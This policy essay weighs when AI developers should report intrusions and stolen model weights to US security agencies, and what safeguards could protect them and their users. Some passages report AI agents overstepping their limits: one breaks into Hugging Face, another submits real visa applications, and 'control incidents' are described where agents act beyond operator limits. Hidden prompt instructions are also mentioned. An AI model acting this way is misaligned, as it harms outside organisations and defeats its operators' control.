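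Outsiders will find it hard to check a review of a company's unreleased model, because the secrecy that defeated EPIC's lawsuit would very likely cover that too. A standing review of new models, with no published rules, would also affect many more people than the NSA's work with Google on one intrusion. VandeHei approves of the review and calls the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking". He argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise to test the best models. If so, the people who review a developer's next model may work close to the people the developer would ask for help with an intruder.

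### The cryptographic weaknesses

The best test so far of whether developers can bring bad news to the NSA came in the second half of 2026, when researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government.

VandeHei reports that they and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This "spooked" the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work.

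Press accounts differ on what exactly the government asked for.

| Account | The reported request |
|---|---|
| *New York Times*, as relayed by AFP | The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research |
| *Financial Times*, as relayed by the German site heise | The NSA asked them to confine the research to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency |
| Axios | The administration asked the companies to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did |

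The first row comes from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) and the second from HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. A suspension would stop the work, whereas the *Financial Times* version would let it continue with the NSA close by. The agency may have asked for one and settled for the other. The NSA did not immediately answer AFP's questions, and no public document contains the request.

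OpenAI did restrict the work internally. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop giving the company's models such problems because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* relays this from The Information, which saw the message, and adds that the company moved the research to a "need to know" basis without ending it. OpenAI has not confirmed the message. The arrangement resembles the narrower version of the NSA's request, but Chen could have decided on it independently.

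On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, jointly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They did not say which kinds and judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The NSA told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, and to isolate and monitor whatever they could not fix at once. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said the next day that the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use. His confirmation is useful because the NCSC had no obvious reason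 to exaggerate an American company's finding.

On 5 December the two companies published a joint statement, also posted on OpenAI's website, saying they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not mention a request to pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they defended testing models for this ability before release. AFP took this to mean that the tests were continuing. The White House circulated the statement anyway, along with one from the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, praising the companies' cooperation.

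Two developers seem to have told the NSA something alarming, received a request they disliked, argued against it in public and suffered no visible punishment. That is encouraging for a company that worries about losing control once it calls an agency. However, the evidence is only days old, and the two developers were in a strong position because the government needed to know what they had found.

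The NSA's own interests conflicted. It protects American secrets with cryptography and reads other countries' secrets by defeating it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies, including American ones, store encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. An agency that does this could gain a great deal from a weakness that nobody else knows about. The ACLU of Northern California had raised a similar worry about Google's flaws in 2010. This time the NSA urged everyone to replace the weak systems, and did so sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei. Outsiders cannot tell whether it used the weaknesses in the meantime. They cannot even calculate how long it had known about them, because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries.

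### Former officials inside the companies

Developers have also recruited people from the agencies. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, an FBI veteran runs its corporate security, and it has recruited from the CIA. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary, and two former senators, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Katrina Mulligan, who manages OpenAI's government business, is a former defence and intelligence official, and Tarun Chhabra, her counterpart at Anthropic, worked on President Biden's National Security Council.

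Critics see such appointments as a sign that the companies have taken the government's side. When OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board, Edward Snowden told people not to trust the company or its products. The worry has some basis, because Nakasone would have a vote if the board had to decide whether to let NSA staff search OpenAI's network. Former colleagues can also talk informally before lawyers have settled what the company may disclose.

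The companies' defence is that they face professional spies and need people who understand them. The head of Strider, a firm that tracks state espionage, told the *Financial Times* that governments now target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly find that experience outside the agencies. A director also owes his duty to the company, and nobody has published evidence that Nakasone or any other recruit passed user data to a former employer. Such recruits may even make a company better at refusing an agency, because they know which requests are routine. They also make an agency's help easier to get and to judge, but they do little to reassure users who already distrust the agency.

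### What users might fear

Chatbot users could reasonably wonder whether the NSA will see their conversations if it helps the developer. Nothing published shows that the NSA has read the public's chatbot conversations through its work as a customer, tester or reviewer of models, and none of these roles requires it to. To test a model, an agency needs the model and some computing power, but not a record of what other people have asked it. Helping with an intrusion could expose users' writing to the agency because the evidence may be mixed in with it.

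Privacy International, a London charity that has challenged GCHQ's hacking in court, has long argued that government hacking makes everyone less secure, because an agency that wants to use a flaw has a reason to leave it open. The NSA's reported use of Mythos strengthens this argument, and although the agency's public warning in December weakens it, one warning can't show what the agency does with flaws it keeps secret.

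Civil-liberties groups that fought the 2015 Act, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried about where data goes after a company hands it over, and that concern fits the events of 2026. Because the Act requires automatic forwarding, a developer that sent indicators to CISA, with which it has no dispute, would also be sharing them with Commerce and Defense, the two departments that restricted Anthropic.

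It is hard to say how many users would leave a chatbot if its provider invited a government agency to investigate a breach. There seems to be no survey of how users would react. General privacy polls would not settle the question, because people often say they worry about surveillance but keep using the same services. Users would probably also be angry with a company that refused help and then lost their conversations to a foreign government.

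### Confidence abroad

Foreign customers have more reason for concern than American ones because US law gives them less protection from American intelligence agencies. Governments that compete with the United States encourage this concern. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the NSA's reported use of Mythos to argue that Western agencies accuse China of what they do themselves. It quotes Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy, who says that Western countries want to keep their ability to attack other countries while denying those countries a deterrent. Global Times obviously benefits from making American AI look dangerous, but the report about the NSA came from the *Financial Times*, so a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia might find it persuasive without trusting Global Times.

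The June directive probably did more harm to confidence abroad than any suspicion of spying. It cut off foreign customers in one day, without any publicly known warning, and showed that they could lose a service for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. RecentlyHeard reported that technology executives and investors complained the restrictions were giving Chinese developers time to catch up. Many of those developers publish their models' weights, so customers can run the models on their own machines, where neither government can switch them off.

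An agency's help after an intrusion would add to these worries mostly if the company kept it secret and a newspaper later revealed it, as happened to Google. Foreign customers are bound to suspect the worst of a leaked arrangement if nobody will describe its terms, whereas they can assess a published one, such as an arrangement that gave the FBI a list of internet addresses.

### Whether companies will hold back bad news

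The agencies themselves would lose the most if developers stopped confiding in them. If Anthropic discovered that someone had copied part of Mythos, the FBI might help to find the thief, but the Commerce Department might impose licensing again after concluding that Anthropic could not protect its models. A company in that position would be tempted to investigate privately before reporting the theft, and each day of delay would help the thief.

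The powers that might worry a developer are spread unevenly among the agencies, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

| Body | Power over developers in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models the June order covers | The executive order |
| NSA | Slows unreleased models | Unnamed sources |
| Commerce Department, which includes CAISI | Imposed and lifted export controls on two models | Public statements by Anthropic and Lutnick |
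| Defense Department, which includes the NSA | Labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk | Court rulings |
| Director of National Intelligence | Leads the task force reviewing how companies report breaches | The task force's charter, as reported by the *Wall Street Journal* |
| FBI and CISA | No restriction on a developer has become public | |

The 2015 Act's limits on regulators offer some protection, but it is uncertain whether an export control or a blacklisting would count as enforcement. The limits do not cover an executive's phone call describing what went wrong, and they would not help much if officials remembered what they had heard. RecentlyHeard reports that industry leaders were unsure who in the administration was making decisions about AI. A company that does not know which other officials will have a say can't easily predict how one agency will treat news of an intrusion.

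So far developers have not behaved as this argument predicts. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses, probably after the June directive had shown what the government could do. Anthropic also made an admission about its defences in August, although an unfriendly official could have used it to justify new restrictions. There is no public evidence that the June directive punished Anthropic for volunteering information. The AZB's source said that regulators had identified the vulnerabilities and that Anthropic added a safeguard against techniques for bypassing Fable 5's protections.

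This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company that decided in July not to report an intrusion would not have announced the decision. Discovering a flaw in the world's encryption also reflects better on a developer than being robbed does. OpenAI kept quiet about its 2023 breach even though it had far less to fear from regulators then than it does now.

The task force could make matters better or worse. It is to review how companies report breaches and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials told the *Journal* that it would leave industry to manage most of the risks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department blacklisted Anthropic, is a member. Developers might reasonably prefer to report breaches to someone other than the officials who decide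 what they may sell.

### What early disclosure achieved

The encryption episode is also the best answer to these doubts. Because the companies spoke up, others could start replacing vulnerable systems before any known attacks on them. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, moved its deadline for switching to post-quantum methods from 2029 to 2027 and hopes to finish most critical systems by the end of March. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the researchers had been responsible and that "we have time". OpenAI and Anthropic brought their switches forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined them in backing the government's guidance.

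The companies could have warned each other without the government, but persuading everyone else would have been much harder. Banks and electricity companies are more likely to spend money on new encryption when the NSA tells them to than when two AI start-ups do. The NSA could also compare the findings with classified knowledge of what other countries can do. British and European officials supported the warning within a day, which suggests that a frank report to one government can also benefit its allies.

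The disclosure came too late to protect some data. The NSA warned that adversaries have already collected encrypted messages to read once they can. New encryption does not protect those copies. The episode is also only partly like an intrusion, because OpenAI and Anthropic could explain a mathematical weakness to the NSA without showing it anything users had written.

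## When a developer should call an agency

A developer whose model weights have just been stolen may have no legal duty to tell any American security agency. As of early December 2026, state AI laws mostly cover incidents that hurt people, and the main federal rule on reporting intrusions has not taken effect. Stricter duties apply to publicly traded companies, military contractors and signatories of the European Union's code of practice for AI.

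### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft of model weights qualifies only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

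Read literally, the law does not count a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it has not yet hurt anyone. A company that finds its weights copied can't know whether the thief will hurt anyone with them, so it would usually have nothing to report. The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this theft would not qualify for the same reason. When a company does report, the state may pass the report to the federal government.

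New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). National Law Review reported that an earlier version listed the theft of model weights as a safety incident in itself. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that aligned the Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so theft alone probably no longer counts. The reports can be brief. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, lists their contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the company was using the model internally, none of which requires logs or disk images.

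The EU's AI Act goes further, obliging providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. This expressly includes the exfiltration of model weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

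Companies with listed shares must disclose material cyber incidents to investors through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* mentions this duty and a separate one for cleared defence contractors. The theft of a leading developer's weights would almost certainly be material. The Attorney General can delay disclosure, initially for up to 30 days, if disclosing the incident would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Companies request the delay through the FBI, so a developer that wants time to deal with a spy before the incident becomes public has a practical reason to call the bureau early.

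The incident-reporting rule that would matter most to developers is still pending. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) left the details to CISA, which sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. The White House was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. The rule would cover incidents that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality, a description that fits stolen model weights well, and it would apply to the information technology sector, among others. A large developer would probably have to comply, although CISA may still narrow the definition of a covered company.

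| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does theft of weights alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
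| EU code of practice (in force for signatories) | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for a breach | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Yes |
| CIRCIA (not in force) | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Probably, if the rule covers the developer |
| SEC rule (in force for listed companies) | Material cyber incident | Four business days after the company decides it is material | SEC filing, open to the public | Yes, if material |
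| Defence contracting rules (in force) | Cyber incident affecting covered defence information or systems | 72 hours | Defense Department | Only if it affects those systems or that information |

A developer that has signed the EU code might have to report stolen weights to EU authorities without having to tell the FBI.

The White House tried to close this gap on 9 October, when its Super Intelligence Force, the task force under the Director of National Intelligence, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) called this a mandate. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the task force described reporting as a national security duty, but the coverage did not specify a penalty or a means of checking compliance. Eight days later,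 according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force's head, Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting. His recommendations are due by about 1 February 2027. The announcement does not seem to have created an enforceable duty, though a developer might be unwise to ignore it.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report the theft of model weights, within 72 hours if it posed an acute national security risk (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). The proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to report safety incidents, and a linked draft would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal ones (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress passed both the Act and the draft,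 a new federal definition would determine whether theft alone counted as a safety incident.

### Official advice and company policies

CISA encourages victims to report immediately with whatever they know and update the report later. This is sensible for a developer, because an agency that hears about an intrusion only after a full investigation has no chance to help stop the theft. Early reporting also helps CISA, which wants to connect reports from different victims. Its new form, introduced on 9 November, includes questions about attackers' methods in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue, which makes reports easier to compare.

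The Justice Department's guide for victims, last revised in 2018, recommends getting to know the local federal agents before an intrusion. It also warns against using a compromised system to discuss the response, since the intruder may be reading the messages. An AI developer should also establish in advance who may call an agency and which machines hold users' conversations.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives voluntary advice about a different kind of emergency, the "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the advice is for the developer to warn affected parties, make any reports the law requires, and then voluntarily send details to the AI centres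 at NIST and the NSA.

Developers' own policies offer less guidance on when to call. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they respond to critical safety incidents, but a company can publish both without saying whom it would call about a theft that had hurt nobody. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's baseline protections. That promise depended on the model's capabilities, so a theft would not have triggered it.

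### What should influence the decision

The best reason to call an agency is evidence that the attacker works for a state, because classified intelligence is the kind of help a company is least able to buy. Signs of a state attacker might include tools that researchers have linked to a foreign service, an intruder who looks for research rather than money, or an interest in dissidents' accounts. None of these signs is conclusive. OpenAI's executives believed in 2023 that their intruder was a lone hacker, but a belief like that isn't conclusive either.

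The theft of weights is a reason to call quickly even if the thief seems to be an ordinary criminal, because he can sell a copy to a government. If the intruder is still moving files, a delay of a few hours could give him time to get a complete model.

A developer also has more reason to call an agency when an intrusion may endanger other organisations, for example because the intruder may have taken customers' passwords or used a flaw that exists on thousands of other networks. Developers have often been slow to warn outsiders about intrusions by their own agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by the co-founder of a security company, reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach and that Google took roughly four months to confirm another. Slow detection causes part of such delays, and a reporting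 rule cannot fix that. But a developer that knows about a danger to others has little excuse for not reporting it.

If a company's logs contain users' conversations, it has reason to limit what it shares with an agency but seldom reason not to call, because it can describe the intrusion without sharing any conversations. A company that assumes calling means handing over its logs may stay silent to protect its users and leave them exposed to the intruder for longer.

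Involving an agency has more drawbacks for a company with staff and customers abroad. European privacy law may restrict data transfers, and foreign customers may distrust an American agency. Foreign employees may also come under suspicion because of their nationality, as early official statements about Abdulrahman Alfozan showed. The company can reduce this risk by giving investigators evidence about particular accounts and actions rather than a list of employees who hold a certain passport. If affected servers or staff are in another country, the company may also need to call an agency there.

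### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how some of these factors combine. Calling pays if

**p × q × r × L > C**

where p is the chance that the attacker is one the agency tracks, q is the chance that the agency then holds usable information, r is the share of the loss that the information would avert, L is the loss and C is the cost of involving the agency. All the numbers that follow are invented.

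If p is 0.3, q is 0.5, r is 0.1 and L is $2 billion, the expected benefit is $30 million. If the intruder looks much more like an unknown criminal, p might be only 0.02, and the benefit would fall to $2 million.

The cost depends on what the company shares. Suppose handing over disk images costs $10 million in legal work, staff time and lost trust, while sharing only indicators costs $500,000. Suppose also that sharing only indicators halves r to 0.05, because the agency has less to work with.

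| Chance that the agency tracks the attacker (p) | Net result of sharing indicators | Net result of sharing disk images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $0.5 million gain | $8 million loss |
| 0.1 | $4.5 million gain | No gain or loss |
| 0.3 | $14.5 million gain | $20 million gain |

With these figures, sharing indicators is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%, and sharing disk images is the better choice only when p is above 19%. At p = 10%, a company that considered only full cooperation or silence would have no reason to prefer either, and would miss the net benefit of sharing indicators alone.

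The company can also send indicators first and then decide whether to share disk images. If the agency recognises an indicator, p rises towards 1 and the case for sharing the images becomes much stronger. If the agency replies that it has found nothing, p should fall, but perhaps not by much, because the agency may be unable to reveal a match that came from a secret source.

A company that counts only its own losses will call too rarely. Suppose the theft would also cost other people $18 billion, for instance because the thief used the model to attack hospitals and banks. At p = 0.02, the total expected benefit of sharing disk images is $20 million, twice the cost. The company counts only its own $2 million, so it does not call. Ignoring harm to others can also make a company share too much once it has called, because C may leave out the harm to users whose conversations the agency reads.

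The formula is better for comparing options than for producing an answer. Nobody has measured r for espionage against an AI developer, and L could easily be ten times higher for a company whose value depends on a few models. The value of r also falls with time, because information that would have stopped a theft may only help to explain it days later. C may be the hardest number to estimate when the company itself could be to blame.

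### When the company may be at fault

A developer can be the victim of an intrusion, a witness to it and a possible suspect all at once. OpenAI had evidence about the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face because its own agent had carried it out. A company that finds strange activity in its logs may not know at first whether an outsider has broken in or one of its own agents has escaped. The federal guidance treats an agent that an adversary has directed, for example through a malicious prompt, differently from one that acts without instructions. Investigators may need days to tell which has happened, and the company has to decide before then whether to call an agency.

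The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that accounts of that summer's events would read like an indictment "containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that a prosecution would still be difficult because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No human at these companies is known to have told an agent to break into anything. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the present statute.

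Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argued that this defence weakens with repetition. The first company whose agent broke out could say it had not known this was possible, but after several such incidents a company can hardly claim to be surprised. If he is right, developers have a reason to fear disclosure, because a report of one intrusion is evidence of what the company knew before the next. But staying silent would not help them much, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed incidents, so the whole industry already knows the risk.

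Officials have sent mixed signals about whom they would investigate. AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that FBI Director Kash Patel suggested the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Clayton said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought the department could use existing statutes against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

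Civil liability looks more likely than prosecution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that making developers liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety. Uren (2026), in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, agreed, describing the intrusions as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. This is a good argument for liability, since a company that pays for the damage has a reason to test more carefully. But liability also makes candid reporting riskier. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a report explaining what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

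Trump's AI task force has set up committees on both incident reporting and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Emil Michael, the official designing the reporting process, comes from the Defense Department, which was in court with Anthropic this year. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that in November the task force discussed letting critical infrastructure companies report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". It described the standards for AI developers separately and didn't mention any such protection for them.

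Developers have disclosed some incidents despite fear of liability. In October Anthropic told the government that a model meant to practise on a copy of an official form had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. No penalty has become public, although the White House announced its reporting mandate in response. Other disclosures came weeks or months late, and CNA notes that some came only after independent researchers discovered the incident. The public record can't show how much of the delay came from legal caution and how much from poor monitoring.

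A company that may be at fault should still warn the organisations its agent entered, at once and directly. The warning should include the times, addresses and stolen credentials, but it need not say who was to blame. The company's lawyers can then give the FBI the same facts and supervise the longer investigation. National Law Review recommends planning for legal privilege, the rule that can keep communications with lawyers out of court, because the federal guidance does not cover it. Privilege can protect the lawyers' analysis but generally not the underlying facts, so it is a poor reason to delay the warning.

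### A graded rule

The evidence supports calling early, sharing little at first and sharing more only when the agency can show that it will help. The rule below applies to developers in the United States that have already made any compulsory reports.

| Incident | Whom to call | What to share |
|---|---|---|
| Minor intrusion that reached nothing sensitive | CISA or an industry sharing group | Indicators |
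| Criminal intrusion with theft or a ransom demand | FBI, with indicators also going to CISA | A description and indicators, while a hired firm examines the disks |
| Signs of a foreign state, even if nothing seems to be missing | FBI and CISA on the same day | Indicators and a timeline, then selected disk images if the agency recognises the attacker |
| Weights copied, or an intruder close to them | FBI by telephone at once, then CISA | Indicators immediately, then images of affected machines that hold no conversations |
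| Suspected theft or spying by an employee | FBI, after a short internal check | Evidence about that person's access and devices |
| The company's own agent has entered another organisation | That organisation first, then the FBI through lawyers | A factual account, with the addresses and credentials the agent used |

In serious cases, a developer would call the FBI first because it has both police powers and intelligence. The developer would send indicators of the intrusion to CISA, because sharing them through its channel carries legal protection while the 2015 information-sharing Act is in force. A developer has little reason to approach the NSA directly unless it does defence work or has found something like a cryptographic weakness. A British developer would call the NCSC.

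A company should admit agency staff to its live network only as a last resort, when it and its contractors cannot remove an intruder. Even then, it can move stored conversations out of reach before letting the staff in. It should also treat any intruder who reaches model weights or important research as a possible state attacker until there is evidence otherwise. Otherwise, a company that does not want to call an agency can persuade itself that the intruder is not a state attacker.

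The best objection to this rule is that the first call may not be cheap, because news of the intrusion may reach officials who can restrict the company's exports. In the invented example, a 1% chance of a restriction costing $1 billion would add $10 million to the cost of sharing indicators. Sharing them would then be worthwhile only if p were above 21%, rather than 1%.

No public case shows an agency treating a victim this way, but after the June directive against Anthropic, a company could reasonably think it possible. Staying silent is also risky, because an agency watching the thief may learn of the theft anyway. If model weights have been stolen, the company should still call because the danger to other people is so large. For a minor intrusion, a developer already in dispute with the government could reasonably ask a response firm to pass on the indicators of compromise without naming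 its client.

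## Safeguards proposed and safeguards already in use

Developers would find it easier to call an agency if the law stopped officials from using their reports against them. Such a rule, called a use limitation, bars officials who receive information for one purpose, such as incident response, from using it for another, such as regulation. Australia adopted one in November 2024.

### Australia's limited-use law

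Australia's *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Act 2024* places a duty on the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which, like GCHQ in Britain, both defends networks and gathers foreign intelligence. A companion Act places a similar duty on the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to serious incidents.

The law protects whatever a victim volunteers about an actual or possible incident, and whatever ASD collects with the victim's consent. ASD may pass this information on only for listed purposes. Neither ASD nor any body that receives it may share it to help investigate or penalise the victim for breaking a law, unless the breach is a crime. Even then, courts cannot admit the information as evidence against the victim in most proceedings, including criminal trials, and nobody can compel ASD's staff to testify about it.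 The police could therefore learn of a company's crime from the company's own report, but would need other evidence to prove it.

The exceptions are large. The law does not protect reports that certain other laws require, so a company may have to send the government an unprotected account of the same events. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) explains in its guidance that regulators can still demand information directly from the company. ASD may also share reports with Australia's other intelligence agencies and with federal enforcement bodies for their ordinary work, so the law does little to limit surveillance.

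The law also protects only the victim company. If an Australian developer gave ASD a log of conversations in which a user described evading tax, the law would not stop investigators from using the log against that user. A developer that wants to protect its users still has to remove their conversations before sharing its logs.

An American version of this law might not have prevented anything like the June directive against Anthropic, which was an export control, not a penalty for breaking a law. The list of permitted purposes might help more, because a department with no enforcement role may use a report only to respond to, mitigate or resolve an incident. But officials could argue that restricting the developer of a stolen model counts as mitigation. A rule meant for AI developers would have to name export controls and government purchasing.

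ASD hopes the law will bring it more technical information sooner. There seems to be no published comparison of voluntary reporting before and after the law took effect. Cyber Daily reported that ASD had noticed private companies reporting incidents much less often and less fully, with critical infrastructure operators the worst. Some of those operators had a legal duty to report, so fear of regulators is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

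The rule takes almost no time to apply during an incident, because the protection is automatic and extends to lawyers and response firms acting for the victim. Its main drawback is that regulators have to build a case against a careless company without the best account of what went wrong. The rule is also complicated, and a parliamentary committee recommended that the government express the protections more clearly, according to *Cyber Security Legislative Package 2024 Rules* (2025), a submission from ASFA, the pension funds' association. Enforcement against the state is weak, because a company that misuses the information can face a civil penalty but the government generally cannot, although individual officials who misuse it may commit an offence.

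### A civilian agency or a promise from an intelligence agency

Governments can also separate the people who help victims from those who regulate or spy. An American company can go to CISA first, but it gives up some expertise, and the separation is incomplete because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires threat indicators to be forwarded automatically to agencies that aren't civilian. Congress would have to end that forwarding before a company could expect what it tells CISA to stay with civilian agencies.

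Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, and it relies on a promise to protect information from the companies it helps. In September 2023 it signed a memorandum with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The NCSC promised not to give the ICO information from a company it was helping unless the company consented. Inside Privacy's *ICO encourages organizations to cooperate with NCSC* points out that the memorandum is not legally binding. However, the memorandum cites the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets GCHQ disclose information only where its own functions require it or for criminal proceedings. An official who broke the promise might therefore also break that law.

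The promise is firmer than an earlier NCSC pledge, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC will no longer flag security breaches to data regulator*, never to pass on specific information "without first seeking the consent of the victim". Read literally, that wording would have let an official ask for consent, be refused and share the information anyway. Britain's National Crime Agency has given a similar undertaking, and *Cyber optics*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes it in the older, looser terms.

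The ICO also said it "looks favorably" on victims of nationally significant incidents who work with the NCSC, and agreed to explore how doing so could reduce their fines. It promised to let companies concentrate on containing the damage immediately after an incident. Neither the ICO nor the NCSC seems to have published how many companies have received lower fines as a result.

The undertaking addresses fear of fines but does nothing about surveillance, because it does not restrict what GCHQ's own intelligence staff may do with a report. According to the UK government's *Incident reporting*, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require regulated organisations to notify their regulator within 24 hours, with a copy to the NCSC, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. The undertaking may then matter less, because the regulator would learn of the most serious incidents even if the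 NCSC did not share what it knew. The bill entered committee stage in the House of Lords in September 2026, and ComplianceHub (2026) expects it to have little practical effect before about 2028. The NCSC would still not be a regulator, and working with it would remain voluntary, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK Cyber Security Bill*.

Britain's arrangement is probably better for a suspected foreign intelligence operation, because the organisation a company calls first can compare the attacker with secret intelligence, whereas CISA would have to ask another agency. A company hit by an ordinary criminal intrusion has little need for that intelligence and more reason to prefer a civilian agency.

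### Limits on what leaves the company

Minimisation means removing or masking personal information that the stated purpose does not require. It is most effective before the data leaves the company, because an agency cannot misuse or lose data it never had. However, it takes time and may remove evidence. For example, an intruder can hide instructions to a chatbot inside an ordinary-looking conversation, and a filter that removes conversations would remove those instructions too. The company should therefore keep a complete, sealed copy of the evidence when it shares the reduced one.

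Another option is to let investigators examine data on machines that the company controls. They can look at what they need, the company records what they open, and nothing leaves without its agreement. This works well for ordinary forensic questions, but not when the agency's most useful knowledge is a secret list of a foreign service's tools, because searching for those tools on the company's machine would reveal the list to the company and perhaps to the intruder. It is then better for the company to send technical traces that contain no personal data, which the agency can compare with its list on its own classified system.

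Deletion dates reduce the risk that an agency will search a victim's data years later for an unrelated purpose, or that hackers will steal it from the agency. Australia's limited-use protection never expires, but the law that created it sets no date for deleting the information. A short deadline can hinder espionage cases, where investigators may identify the attacker only after an informant or another victim comes forward. It can also conflict with prosecutors' duty to preserve evidence for the defence. An agency can reduce both problems by keeping the indicators and deleting the personal material.

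A company can settle most of these safeguards in writing before an intrusion. Google and the NSA reportedly started drafting their agreement about a month after Google detected the 2010 intrusion, but an intruder might need only hours to copy model weights.

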